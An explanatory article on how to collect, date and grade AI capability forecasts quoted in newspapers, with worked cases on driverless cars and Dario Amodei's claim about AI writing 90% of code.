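# How accurate have AI capability claims in newspapers been since 2000?

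## What counts as a capability claim, and what earlier counts found

CBS News' *Are You Ready For Cars Driving Themselves?* reported in January 2008 that General Motors executives predicted self-driving cars "could be ready for sale within a decade". None was on sale ten years later. By September 2026, however, Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, was running driverless taxis in 14 cities, as Compton (2026) reported in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*.

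Newspapers have printed forecasts like the carmaker's throughout this century. Reporters ask company heads, scientists, officials and critics what artificial intelligence (AI) will soon be able to do. AI here means computer systems that do work such as driving, translating or reading medical scans. Anyone measuring how often the answers come true must first decide which statements count as capability claims.

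A capability claim is a statement that an AI system will or will not be able to do a specific thing by a stated date or within a stated period. The definition includes claims by doubters. Sebastian Thrun, a Stanford computer scientist whose team had just come second in a Pentagon race for driverless cars, said in the same 2008 story that General Motors' goal was technically attainable. But given the regulations in many countries, he was not confident that the cars would reach showrooms within ten years, and they did not.

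Many statements about AI don't count as claims here because they have no date. In 1961 Marvin Minsky, one of the field's founders, offered to bet that an IBM 704 computer, if properly programmed, could read printed letters faster than a person. John Pierce of Bell Labs replied, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?" The exchange appears in Luke Muehlhauser's 2016 study of past AI forecasts, written for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker. A claim's due date is the last day on which it can come true as worded, and a near-term claim is one due within ten years of being made. News reports can give different due dates for the same claim. General Motors' "within a decade" meant by January 2018, but ABC News' *CES 2008* (2008) gave 15 years for the forecast that the company's chief executive was about to make.

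### Four readings of one sentence

The capability named in a claim is harder to define than the date. "Cars will drive themselves" can mean that a system manages the task in a test, that a company sells a product that does it, that many people use the product, or that jobs, costs or road deaths change as a result. Reporters and the people they quote switch between these meanings without saying so. The 2008 story covered a 60-mile race that six teams had finished (a test), cars for sale by about 2018 (a product) and Thrun's hope of halving the 42,000 deaths a year on American roads (an effect).

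Google co-founder Sergey Brin gave a good example of a capability claim on 25 September 2012, when California's governor, Jerry Brown, came to Google's headquarters to sign a law on driverless cars. *governor visits google signs bill to ok driverless cars* (Mountain View Voice, 2012) quotes Brin as saying that you could "count on one hand" the years before people would be able to experience the technology. That means five years at most, so the deadline for his claim was September 2017.

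If experiencing it means riding in a test car, the claim was already true when it was made, because Brown had arrived in a self-driving Prius, according to *Calif. governor signs driverless cars bill* (Chea, 2012). If it means using a product, the claim came true late, because no company was offering the public rides without a human driver in September 2017. Wide use took longer still. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) cites state regulator data showing that Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026. That is about 51,000 rides a day in one state, too few to have a visible effect on the number of deaths nationwide.

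Other reporters described Brin's remarks that day differently. Chea, writing for the Associated Press, reported his prediction that autonomous vehicles would be commercially available within a decade. That moves the due date to 2022 and leaves unclear whether a ride for hire counts or the car must be for sale. The technology would be "widely available" in a handful of years, according to a news report that a campaign group reposted as Consumer Watchdog's *Jerry Brown Signs Driverless Car Bill*. The different versions of his remarks thus include one claim that was true at once, one that failed and one that is open to argument.

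### Did experts do better than outsiders?

Few people have counted near-term claims. The best-known count covers forecasts of human-level AI, meaning a machine that matches people across the whole range of mental work, which is vaguer and further off. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a collection of 257 predictions about AI since 1950, which Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had gathered for the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Of these, 95 gave some idea of when human-level AI would arrive. Armstrong turned each of the 95 into a single year, taking the middle of a range or the year by which a forecaster gave even odds of its arrival.

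The two authors then split the 95 forecasts into 62 by experts and 33 by non-experts, and found the two groups similar. Human-level AI was predicted to arrive 16 to 25 years after the time of writing by 21 of the experts and 13 of the non-experts. The 15 forecasts that had already failed had a similar spread. The authors concluded that expertise did not improve predictions of the date. They also tested the idea that forecasters predict human-level AI will arrive just before their own deaths, and found little support for it, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) repeated the finding about experts.

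The split between experts and non-experts in Armstrong and Sotala (2012) rested on a misread spreadsheet. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public version of the data has no column dividing the two groups. Eight columns record how each person arrived at a forecast, such as by a causal model or a philosophical argument. One of them, "expert authority", applies to 62 entries, exactly the number of supposed experts. As far as Grace could tell, the label covered experts who gave a date on intuition alone and outsiders who relied on an expert's opinion. An AI researcher who had backed a date with an argument was therefore counted as a non-expert.

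Five people, including the roboticist Rodney Brooks and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, appeared in both the expert and non-expert groups. The AI researcher Marcus Hutter was counted as a non-expert and the magazine journalist Brad Darrach as an expert. Grace found only about ten plainly misplaced entries among the 95, so the column was of some use as a guide to expertise, but she thought the result was too muddled for anyone to learn much about experts from it.

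In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Sotala (2016) accepted the correction. Because of a misunderstanding, the paper had misinterpreted how he coded the data. He still held the broader conclusion that AI experts are poor at predicting when human-level AI will arrive, because the experts disagreed widely, many old predictions had failed, and psychological research on expertise gives little reason to expect skill at such a task. The first two reasons are weaker than they sound. Wide disagreement means that many individual forecasters must be wrong, but the middle of the group's forecasts could still be informative, as the research project AI Impacts pointed out in *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015). Only fifteen predictions had failed, most of them from before the slump in AI research of the 1980s and 1990s.

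Meanwhile, AI Impacts, where Grace worked, had cleaned the collection to make its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*. Its researchers removed survey averages, duplicates and repeat forecasts by the same person within ten years, added some that the original search had missed, and ended with 65 forecasts. They sorted the forecasters into four groups by what they worked on, and AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* gives the median date for each group since 2000. Armstrong ran his own tally on the same groups, which Grace published with her correction. In the table, "AGI researchers" are people working specifically on artificial general intelligence, a system with abilities as broad as a human's.

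| Group | Forecasts since 2000 | Median year for human-level AI | Armstrong's tally: 10–25 years ahead | Armstrong's tally: over 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 13 | 2033 | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 16 | 2051 | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 6 | 2031 | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 6 | 2101 | 13% | 50% |

The groups' forecasts differ by decades, although two of the rows rest on six forecasts each. Optimists may be more likely to go into AI, or people in the field may know something others don't. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* acknowledges that expertise is hard to rule out as an explanation. It is too early to tell whether any group is more accurate, because the earliest of the four medians is 2031.

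The forecast dates depend on how words are converted into years. Armstrong's midpoint rule dates a forecast of AI "within about 100 years" to 50 years after it was made. AI Impacts instead used the first year in which the speaker implied that AI was more likely than not, which moved the median forecast in the cleaned data from 2030 to 2037.

### Old forecasts in their original words

In 2016, Muehlhauser read several histories of AI and tracked down many of the original forecasts to check the common view that the field's experts have always promised too much. He agreed that there was a period of hype that peaked between 1956 and 1973, but thought later writers had exaggerated it.

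His best example is Herbert Simon, another founder of the field, who predicted in 1960 that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". People often cite this as a forecast of human-level AI, but in the surrounding passage Simon separates what machines could technically do from what it would be economical to have them do. He expected people to keep their advantage in rough manual work, some kinds of problem solving and face-to-face service, so he predicted the capability but denied most of its effect on jobs. Machines still did not have that capability by 1980.

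Another often-cited forecast may be a misquotation. In a 1970 *Life* magazine article, Darrach quoted Minsky as promising a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it. Bert Raphael, who had spent a lot of time with Darrach for the article, complained of quotations that were "imaginary or completely out of context". Darrach also called Alan Turing "Ronald". Armstrong and Sotala cite the article as an example of a prediction that AI was just around the corner, and Darrach is the journalist listed under expert authority in their spreadsheet.

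According to Muehlhauser, few experts after about 1973 talked of human-level AI as a medium-term prospect. The boom of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs that reproduced a specialist's decisions on one narrow task, and some of these saved their users money. By 1986, the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation was saving an estimated $40 million a year with a program that configured customers' orders. Wang and Potter found only three individual forecasts of human-level AI made between 1971 and 1992, so their collection leaves out nearly everything people were predicting about AI in the 1980s.

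The collection also draws heavily on a few sources. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the 65 forecasts came from the earliest AI scientists (5), a circle of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s (18), and people Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012 (23). How forecasts are collected affects which ones are found, just as collecting famous quotations turns up mostly famous failures. The searchers here belonged to some of the same circles as the forecasters, so others might have found a different set.

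### From distant AI to dated claims

Very little of this applies to a carmaker's promise for 2018. Only 15 of the 95 forecasts in the 2012 count had come due and failed, so Armstrong and Sotala were mainly measuring how far forecasters agreed with one another, which is a poor measure of accuracy. The forecasters also weren't all predicting the same event. When Kruel asked about machines "roughly as good as humans", the AI researcher Nils Nilsson took this to mean AI that could do about 80% of human jobs at least as well as people. Pei Wang took it to mean a system that processed information on the same principles as a human mind, whatever it could do, and such a system might not affect any jobs.

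The theory behind the pessimism also applies only in part. Psychologists who study expertise find that experts do well at tasks that repeat, break into parts and bring quick feedback. Predicting when human-level AI will arrive has almost none of these features, but a near-term claim has more of them. An engineer who promises a driverless car in five years will find out whether he was right and can use that to improve his next prediction.

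However, Armstrong and Sotala note that managers estimate the length of projects well only when they are not directly involved, and the executives whom newspapers quote are usually involved. Only a count of near-term claims can show which of these opposing effects is stronger.

A few attempts have come closer. Levermore (2023) scored dated milestones from a survey of AI researchers. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked at forecasts of ten years or more on all subjects but could conclude little, because forecasters had worded them too loosely and rarely stated their confidence as a number.

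The closest thing to a count of near-term AI claims is in a 2014 paper by Armstrong and colleagues. They split the predictions for 2009 that Kurzweil had published in a book ten years earlier into 172 statements. Nine volunteers worked through the list in random order, each judging as many statements as they were willing to and allowing two years' grace. They rated 27% true, 15% weakly true, 14% weakly false and 32% false, and could not classify the rest. Armstrong and colleagues thought the combined 42% rated true or weakly true was impressive, given how specific many of the statements were.

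The evidence is limited, though, because the predictions all come from one book by Kurzweil, and one volunteer, who assessed the entire list, supplied about a third of the 531 verdicts. The more useful finding may be that scores depend on who does the scoring, since an assessment that Kurzweil himself commissioned gave him 102 out of 108.

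## Collecting claims from newspapers and recording them

Kurzweil's 172 statements all came from one book, so Armstrong and colleagues knew they had the full set. But newspaper claims are spread across millions of articles, and two people who search them differently can arrive at different accuracy rates even if they would judge every claim the same way.

### The procedure

The first step is to choose which outlets and years to cover. Brennen and Nielsen, in *An Industry-Led Debate*, studied eight months of AI coverage in six mainstream British news outlets. Right-leaning outlets stressed economics and geopolitics, while left-leaning ones stressed ethics and discrimination, so a collector needs both. Nielsen, in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, cites a comparison of British, Chinese and Indian coverage from 2011 to 2022, in which each country's debate about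 AI followed its own priorities and fears. A collection drawn only from American business pages would therefore be skewed toward American business forecasts.

How many claims researchers can judge depends on the years they cover. Every near-term claim made before 6 December 2016 has now reached its due date. A collection that stops there has no open claims, but it leaves out the whole chatbot boom.

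A workable search pairs words for the technology ("artificial intelligence", "driverless", "speech recognition", "robot") with words for time ("within five years", "by 2015", "next decade") and requires both to appear within a few lines of each other. It also needs phrases that doubters use, such as "decades away" and "will never", or the results will lean towards optimistic claims. The terms have to be the ones reporters use. *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* (Barakat, 2024) found "chatbot" or "chatbots" 180 times in a set of New York Times articles, but "large language models" and "natural language processing", the technical terms for what lies behind them, fewer than 20 times. A search on the technical terms would have missed most of the coverage. A useful check is whether the search finds a few claims already known to be in the archive.

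The next step is to read every search result and keep each claim that names a capability and gives a date or period, however dull the claim is and whether or not its outcome is already known. Recording the number of results read and the reasons for rejecting any lets others repeat the work.

Each claim that survives gets a row in the claim table. Here are the columns, filled in for Brin's remark of 2012.

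| Column | What goes in it | Brin's remark |
|---|---|---|
| Date | The day the speaker made the claim | 25 September 2012 |
| Speaker | Name, and post at the time | Sergey Brin, co-founder of Google |
| Outlet | The earliest report that quotes the speaker | Mountain View Voice |
| Claim | The capability and any conditions, as close to the speaker's words as possible | You could "count on one hand" the years until people can experience driverless cars |
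| Due date | A full date, worked out by the conversion rule below | 25 September 2017 |
| Source type | Company leader, company researcher, academic, government or commentator (analysts, journalists, authors) | Company leader |
| Wording | Flat ("will"), hedged ("could", "probably", "I think") or numerical (a stated probability) | Flat |
| Stake | Direct (the speaker or employer gains money if people believe the claim), reputational (the public knows the speaker for the view) or none apparent | Direct |
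| Verdict and year achieved | Whether and when the thing happened | Blank until the rest of the row is complete |

The verdict goes in last because a recorder who already knows that a claim failed is more likely to overlook a "probably" or settle on the earlier of two possible due dates. It is better still if a second person enters the verdict.

### Three ways to sample

Searching one archive in full, as described above, is slow. Most people who have collected AI forecasts have instead started from quotations that were already famous, which is quicker.

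The forecasts people repeat are mostly failures, because one that comes true soon looks like common sense. Some collectors also leave out the successes on purpose. Keenable's web page *AI predictions that missed their deadlines*, with a cut-off of 28 August 2026, lists 44 claims by 30 people and includes a claim only if its deadline passed unmet. Boys Who Cried AI's *Methodology & scope* covers forecasts of human-level AI and of severe job losses. Under its rules, a forecast whose date has passed is included only if events have falsified it or the forecaster has retracted it. A list of failures is legitimate, and Keenable's title makes clear that its list is one, but readers can't use such a list to calculate a hit rate or conclude that forecasters usually fail.

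Collectors who include successful predictions may still choose which ones to record by fame. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) is a scorecard of what its compilers call the "loudest" public predictions about AI. By mid-August 2026 they had logged twelve and settled five. Of those five, only the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 had come true. In *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, the programmer Dan Luu went through the predictions of the most widely cited AI sceptic he had come across. Taking everything a person has predicted prevents a collector from picking only the silliest quotations, but Luu still chose the person by fame.

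The State of AI Report, an annual survey of the field, is a good contrast because its publishers score every forecast they make. Each edition ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months, which are graded in the next edition. According to the report, the forecasts made from 2018 to 2025 produced 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. The publishers may be lenient in grading themselves, but readers would notice if they dropped a miss.

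| Collection | What gets in | Claims settled | Came true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keenable | Only claims that missed their deadline | 44 | None, by design |
| AI Forecast Ledger | The "loudest" predictions | 5 | 1 (20%) |
| State of AI Report | All of one publisher's forecasts | 69 | 33 (48%), or 57% with half credit for partial hits |

It would be easy to read the last two rows as evidence that loud forecasters are much worse than careful ones. They may be, but selection could produce the whole gap. Suppose that a share *h* of all claims come true, and that a failed claim is *m* times as likely as a successful one to end up in the collection. The collection will then show a hit rate of

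*h* / (*h* + *m*(1 − *h*)).

If 48% of claims come true but collectors are four times as likely to record a miss as a hit, their collection will show a hit rate of 19%. A factor of four seems plausible for quotations that survive because people enjoy laughing at them.

Luck is the other problem with five claims. Statisticians handle it with the Wilson score, which gives the range of true hit rates that fit a record of a given length. For a record of *n* claims with a share *p* correct, the ends of the range are

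(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

where *z* is 1.96 for the usual 95% range. One hit in five gives a range from 4% to 62%, and 33 in 69 gives 36% to 59%. So the five settled claims would fit almost any view of AI forecasters, even if someone had drawn them at random. The formula corrects only for small numbers. It does nothing about a collector who prefers misses.

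### Extraction by machine

Language models could let researchers collect a large sample of claims without years of reading. The software picks out predictions from a large body of text, searches the web for what happened and judges how accurate each one was. It also works on podcasts that another program has transcribed.

The Prediction Archive is a public database of tens of thousands of predictions on all subjects, going back decades. It ranked the economist Alex Tabarrok as the best individual predictor in the world. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Prediction Archive*, explains that the ranking uses the Wilson score, which rewards a long record as well as an accurate one. Someone with 90 correct predictions out of 100 would easily beat someone with 9 out of 10. The economist Bryan Caplan was more accurate than Tabarrok but ranked lower because he had made fewer predictions.

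Tabarrok also warned readers to treat the numbers with caution, because some of what the AI marks as predictions seems to be about contemporary events. Statements about the present are usually right, because the speaker can look up the facts, so counting them as predictions raises the hit rate. This favours people who comment on the news over people who stick to forecasts. A model can also turn a vague statement such as "automation will spare people dull work" into an entry with a due date, although nobody could say what would count as a miss.

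In 2026 The Economist used AI to test the predictions in its leaders, the unsigned editorials that give the paper's view. This method removes the collector's preference for famous failures, at least among the paper's own forecasts. But the predictions cover all subjects and are the paper's opinions, not those of people it quotes, so the results provide little evidence about the accuracy of AI claims in its news pages.

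In a July 2026 editorial, The Economist (2026) admitted that it had made a bad forecast about oil. In late April it had said that traders were in "la-la land" for expecting the price to fall to $88 a barrel by the end of the year, but a little over two months later oil cost just over $70. The editorial, which the novelist Arnon Grunberg quotes in *Prediction*, describes the paper's record as good when it departs moderately from the consensus and worse when its predictions are outlandish. If that holds for AI as well, a collection of famous quotations will have a low hit rate even if the collector doesn't favour failures, because people remember outlandish predictions.

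A sensible compromise for newspaper claims is to have a model search widely for possible claims and a person read everything it flags. The model should err on the side of flagging too much, because the reader can reject a false hit in seconds but never sees a claim the model missed. To estimate how many claims the model misses, the reader can check a few hundred randomly chosen articles by hand and compare the results with the model's.

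### Who gets quoted

Even a complete search of every newspaper would give a skewed picture of what people believed about AI, because reporters choose whom to interview. Brennen's 2018 study of British coverage found that nearly 60% of the articles took a company's product, initiative or announcement as their starting point. Companies supplied 33% of the distinct sources, and academics 17%.

Industry's share was higher in the New York Times. Barakat and her colleagues sampled the paper's AI articles from January to March 2024 and recorded where everyone mentioned in them worked. Of the people mentioned, 61% worked in the commercial technology industry and 3.5% in civil society organisations. Of the people quoted, 67% worked in the industry.

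The two figures don't show that industry's share doubled in six years, because one comes from six British outlets over eight months and the other from a single American newspaper over three months. Neither team counted forecasts, so companies' share of dated capability claims could be higher or lower than these figures. Articles about product launches seem likely to quote executives on what the product will do in two years, which would push the share up.

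Academics in news coverage of AI are less independent of industry than the label "academic" suggests. The Reuters Institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?* used Google Scholar profiles to list the 150 most cited AI academics in Britain and the 150 most cited in the United States, then counted how often each appeared in 34 British and 80 American news outlets between September 1980 and September 2019. The 16% of scholars with industry ties received 64.8% of the mentions but only 18.3% of the academic citations. The ten most mentioned scholars received 76.9% of the mentions in Britain and 70% in the United States. More than half of the scholars in each country were never mentioned.

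Companies have large press offices that get their scientists into the news, but they also hire scientists who are already well known. The researchers could not say whether company jobs lead to news coverage or the reverse. Reporters also go back to the same people. One told the researchers that when you find someone who speaks well, "you kind of stick to them for maybe too long".

This makes source types harder to compare, because a collection with forty claims by academics may hold the views of only ten people, most of them with a company connection. Barakat also noticed that the Times usually turned to industry insiders for expert opinion on what a technology could do, and typically presented experts from outside the industry as sceptics or contrarians. If that is common, academics will seem more pessimistic in newspapers than they are, and whether they look accurate will depend on how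 fast the technology moved.

The mix of speakers also affects any overall hit rate. If company claims came true 30% of the time and everyone else's 60%, a newspaper that took two-thirds of its claims from companies would have a hit rate of 40%, and one that took a third would have 50%, even though each group was equally accurate in both newspapers. So it makes more sense to give a rate for each source type than one rate for "newspapers".

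### Which claims come due first

A claim about next year can be judged long before a claim about the next decade. By August 2026, AI Forecast Ledger had settled five forecasts, all due by the end of 2025, and only one had come true, a hit rate of 20%. Seven more were still open. The hit rate will rise to 67% if all seven come true and fall to 8% if none does. The 20% therefore covers only the forecasts with the shortest deadlines, which are the hardest to meet.

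Counting claims as soon as they resolve can distort hit rates. Suppose ten people say in 2020 that ten different things will happen by 2030, and five of them are right, with one success every two years from 2022. A count at the end of 2026 will find three successes and no failures, because no claim can fail until 2030. That gives a hit rate of 100%, when the real rate is 50%. Claims that AI will *not* do something by 2030 produce the opposite error, because they can fail at any time but cannot succeed until the last day. Calculating hit rates only from claims whose due dates have passed, regardless of when the answer became known, avoids both errors.

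This reference uses a hand-picked sample that starts from well-known claims. The search was as thorough for successes as for failures, but it did not cover any newspaper in full, so the sample's hit rates should not be taken as the rates for all AI claims in newspapers. Comparisons between groups within the sample are also unreliable. An executive's missed deadline gets more attention than a professor's, so executives probably look less accurate than they are in any such collection.

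### Rules for recording a claim

Claims should be recorded in the speaker's words, not the headline's. Barakat gives "AI will replace creative talent" as an example of what headlines suggest. It includes no speaker or date, and whoever wrote it may never have met the person who made the forecast. If the article contains no dated claim, the headline can't be used in place of one. Collectors' own labels can also distort claims. AI Forecast Ledger labels a forecast by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, "Radiologists obsolete". He had said that people should stop training radiologists because software would soon outperform them, which is advice about training and a claim about skill.

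The record of a claim should include any conditions, such as "if regulators allow it", and any stated probability. Keenable's list of missed deadlines includes a probabilistic forecast by Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, but grades only the early end of the range he thought plausible, as its compilers note. A forecaster who puts the chance at 10% by one date and 50% by a date ten years later has not failed when the first date passes, because he gave a 90% chance that the event would not have happened by then.

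The claim tables convert vague periods into fixed ones. "A couple of years" means two years, "a few" or "a handful" means five, "several" means seven and "within a decade" means ten. A range such as "five to ten years" means the upper limit, and "by 2020" means by 31 December 2020. These choices favour the speaker, and another collector might fairly take "a few" to mean three. Scoring the table both ways shows which verdicts change. Words such as "soon" and "the near future" set no date, so the tables leave out claims that offer nothing more specific.

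The main tally counts a repeated claim once per speaker and subject. Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla, has six of the 44 entries on Keenable's list, which gives every separate commitment its own row. Four concern self-driving cars and two concern machines smarter than people, so he counts twice in the main tally. This keeps one person who makes many claims from having too much influence on the results. The tally uses the earliest claim on each subject with a traceable report, so the collector can't choose the worst one. This is a little unfair to people who learn from their mistakes, so later claims can stay in the table as rows outside the tally.

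Ten articles with the same quotation are one piece of evidence and should share one row, which names the earliest article. News agency stories run in many papers at once, and reporters also borrow from each other. Some journalists admitted to the Reuters Institute researchers that they take quotations from other outlets' articles or from press releases. A tabloid reporter described rewriting such material as "basically bridging the line with stealing".

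*Each person's recorded role is the one the newspaper gives.* A professor who also works for a company is recorded as an academic if the newspaper introduces her as one. Her company's interest goes in the stake column, so that role and interest can be distinguished later.

It helps to record whether each speaker expected AI to succeed or fail. Keenable's list classes only two of its 44 entries as too pessimistic about AI: Rodney Brooks's prediction that the deep-learning era would end by 2020, and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's claim about chess in the 1960s. David Levy's entry looks misclassified. Levy, a chess master, won a bet in 1978 that no computer would beat him, but he is on the list for later extensions of the bet, which he lost, so he too had underestimated the machines.

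### A forecast that lost half its meaning

Quotations change as writers repeat them. In a well-known case, Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, is usually said to have predicted in 2014 that at least half of all searches would use speech or images within five years. Marketing articles later turned this into a forecast that half of all searches would be by voice by 2020.

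The two versions can get opposite verdicts. If people had made 30% of their searches by voice and 25% with a picture by 2019, Ng would have been right and the forecast in the marketing articles would have been wrong. A scorer using the later version would be judging Ng on a claim he didn't make. Dropping the images made the claim much harder to fulfil, while moving the date to 2020 made it slightly easier.

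The retelling also hides what kind of claim the forecast was. Both versions are about how widely people would use speech recognition, not whether it works, so a collector who records the forecast as a claim about whether it works changes it a second time. Only the original interview can justify including the forecast in a claim table, because the usual story is a retelling.

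## Judging whether a claim came true and scoring it

Ng's forecast about searches can be graded right or wrong on the same figures, depending on which version of it the grader uses. Even a claim's original wording leaves the grader some freedom, so it is best to set the grading rules before anyone looks up what happened.

Each claim gets one of six verdicts. Suppose someone said in 2010 that software would mark school essays as well as teachers by 2015.

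| Verdict | When it applies | The essay claim |
|---|---|---|
| On time | The claim came true as worded by the due date | Software matches teachers in 2014 |
| Late | The thing happened after the due date | Software matches teachers in 2019 |
| Not yet | The due date has passed and the thing still hasn't happened | Software still can't match teachers |
| Overtaken | The thing happened sooner than the speaker said was possible | A doubter said "not before 2030", and software managed it in 2019 |
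| Unclear | The evidence can't settle the matter | Nobody has compared software with teachers |
| Open | The due date is still ahead | The speaker had said 2035 |

A doubter's correct prediction in 2010 that software would not manage the task by 2015 is also scored "on time", because the claim came true as worded. The label does sound odd for a prediction that nothing would happen.

### The order of decisions

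Before looking for evidence, a grader decides what the claim means, then when it was due to come true, then what evidence would settle it. Otherwise, a grader who knows that cars drove themselves on a test track in 2017 will be tempted to read "cars will drive themselves" as a claim about test tracks.

The grader should interpret a claim using the speaker's words, the passage around them and the question the speaker was answering. The grader then decides whether the claim is about a test, a product, wide use or an effect on the world. A claim with two deadlines gets two rows. Hedges go in the wording column and don't affect the verdict, because otherwise a claim that something "may" happen could never be judged false.

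The grader takes the due date from the conversion rules for vague periods. For the evidence, the grader writes down a measure, a threshold and the period the measurement must cover. If nobody has directly measured what was claimed, the grader can use the nearest substitute, but should note whether it is likely to overstate or understate the result.

A missed claim stays at "not yet" until someone can show that what it predicted has happened. This is slightly unfair to speakers whose forecasts came true without anyone noticing.

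Two people should separately decide what each claim means, judge whether it came true and score it, because judges can disagree. Kurzweil scored his own predictions for 2009 far more generously than Armstrong's volunteers did.

The graders should report how often they agreed before they discuss their differences. Raw agreement can be flattering, though. Say two graders sort 20 claims into "on time" and everything else, each calls five of them on time, and they agree on 16. That is 80% agreement, but two people handing out five "on time" verdicts each at random would agree on 62.5% of claims on average. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this by measuring how much of the remaining distance the graders covered:

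(0.80 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.625) = 0.47.

On the scale for agreement between graders, 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. If graders still disagree after discussing a claim, researchers should publish both verdicts with the reasons.

### Ninety per cent of the code

On 10 March 2025 Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, made a claim that people have since graded true, false and nearly true. The official transcript is the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025). When the council's president asked how AI would affect jobs, Amodei said programming was not far from a world in which AI writes 90% of the code, and added, "I think we'll be there in three to six months". He said that a year from then AI might be writing "essentially all" of it. He said programmers would still have to specify what they wanted, make the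 design decisions and judge whether a design was secure, although he expected AI to take over those tasks eventually.

These are two hedged claims. The first was due by 10 September 2025, taking the upper end of the range, and the second by 10 March 2026. Fortune (2025) soon dropped the hedges, reporting that within three to six months AI "will be writing 90% of all the code produced" and, in a photo caption, that Amodei said AI would be writing all code by the same time next year.

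The hard part is deciding what "the code" means. Amodei was answering a question about employment in general, and he spoke of a "world", so the natural reading is programming everywhere. The AI safety group Redwood Research chose a more charitable reading, Anthropic's own code, in Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*

A grader also has to decide which lines of code to count. Graders usually count merged code, which a team has accepted into its shared codebase, but programmers also write scripts that they run once and discard. In an online discussion titled *Dario Amodei*, one grader called the claim "False in the relevant sense" and rejected line counts altogether. Someone else replied that lines were a fairly natural measure of the amount of code.

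Nobody measured how much of the world's code AI was writing in September 2025. The closest estimate is in the *AI-assisted engineering Q4 impact report* from DX, a company that sells tools for tracking the work of engineering teams. Developers at 266 companies estimated that AI wrote 22% of their merged code in the last quarter of 2025, excluding code that people had heavily rewritten. Developers may misjudge their own share, but almost certainly not by enough to explain the gap between 22% and the claimed 90%.

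*Who is using AI to code?* (2026), a paper in *Science*, detects AI-written code instead of relying on people's memory. Its researchers trained a classifier to recognise AI-written functions in more than 30 million contributions to the code-sharing site GitHub, and estimated that AI wrote 29% of Python functions in the United States. The abstract says "currently", but Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* makes clear that the figure is for the end of 2024, before Amodei spoke. Nolan (2026), in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code*, reported it as the share AI writes "now". Graders need the date of the measurement, which can be more than a year before publication.

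For the second deadline, DX's *AI-generated merged code holds steady at ~30%* (2026) put the share at 27.4% in the first quarter of 2026, again based on developers' own estimates. DX's *State of AI Impact in Engineering* (2026), published in July, gave 34% for the same quarter and 52% for the next. DX had said it would start comparing the survey with automatic tracking, which may explain the two first-quarter figures. Neither figure is close to "essentially all", but the later report shows the share rising 18 points in the next quarter, so the verdict could soon change from "not yet" to "late".

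Other researchers count only the code that programmers openly label as written by AI. *A year of AI disclosure in critical packages* (2026) covers 5,682 repositories behind the most widely used open-source packages, where the share of code changes with an explicit AI marker rose from 0.48% in August 2025 to 5.32% in July 2026. On 1 December 2026, Amplifying (2026) found such markers on 17.8% of a sample of recent public pull requests (proposals to change a project's code).

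Both figures are minimums because undeclared use leaves no marker. A minimum can prove a claim but not disprove it, so neither figure helps settle this one.

**Code at Anthropic.** Before February 2025, Anthropic's AI model, Claude, wrote a low single-digit percentage of the company's merged code. That September, Amodei put the share of all Anthropic's code at "70, 80, 90%". In October he told Marc Benioff, who runs the software company Salesforce, that his prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then qualified this with "on many teams". Redwood Research disagreed, estimating that in October Claude wrote about 50% of merged lines across the company and around 90% on a minority of teams. Counting every useful script would bring the company-wide share closer to 90%. The estimate draws partly on private conversations with Anthropic employees, so outsiders can't check it.

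By January 2026 Boris Cherny, head of Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, was saying that AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of the company's code. A spokesperson told Nolan the figure was 70% to 90%. Anthropic's *Understand Claude Code's impact with contribution metrics* gives the same range for code written "with Claude Code assistance", a looser standard that would include code written largely by a person.

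The best measurement is in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which reports that Claude had written more than 80% of the company's merged code as of May 2026. Anthropic calls this figure conservative because its tracking has gaps and some of the remaining lines were also machine-generated. Its leaders put the share at 90% or more when they include scripts and experimental code.

| Reading of "the code" | 90% by 10 September 2025 | Essentially all by 10 March 2026 |
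|---|---|---|
| Merged code at companies in general | Not yet: 22% in late 2025, 52% by mid-2026 | Not yet: 27% or 34% at the time |
| Merged code at Anthropic | Not yet: about 50% in October 2025, over 80% in May 2026 | Not yet: still "more than 80%" in May 2026 |
| All useful code at Anthropic, including scripts | Unclear: closer to 90% than to 50% in October 2025 | Unclear: leaders' estimates only |
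| Code by some teams or engineers | On time: about 90% on some teams | On time: Cherny wrote none by hand |

The evidence about teams in the bottom row dates from October 2025, so that row's verdict could be generous by a few weeks. The top row fits the transcript best, so the recorded verdict is "not yet" on both claims. Amodei was less wrong than that suggests, because he was right about the direction and, at his own company, not far off on the date.

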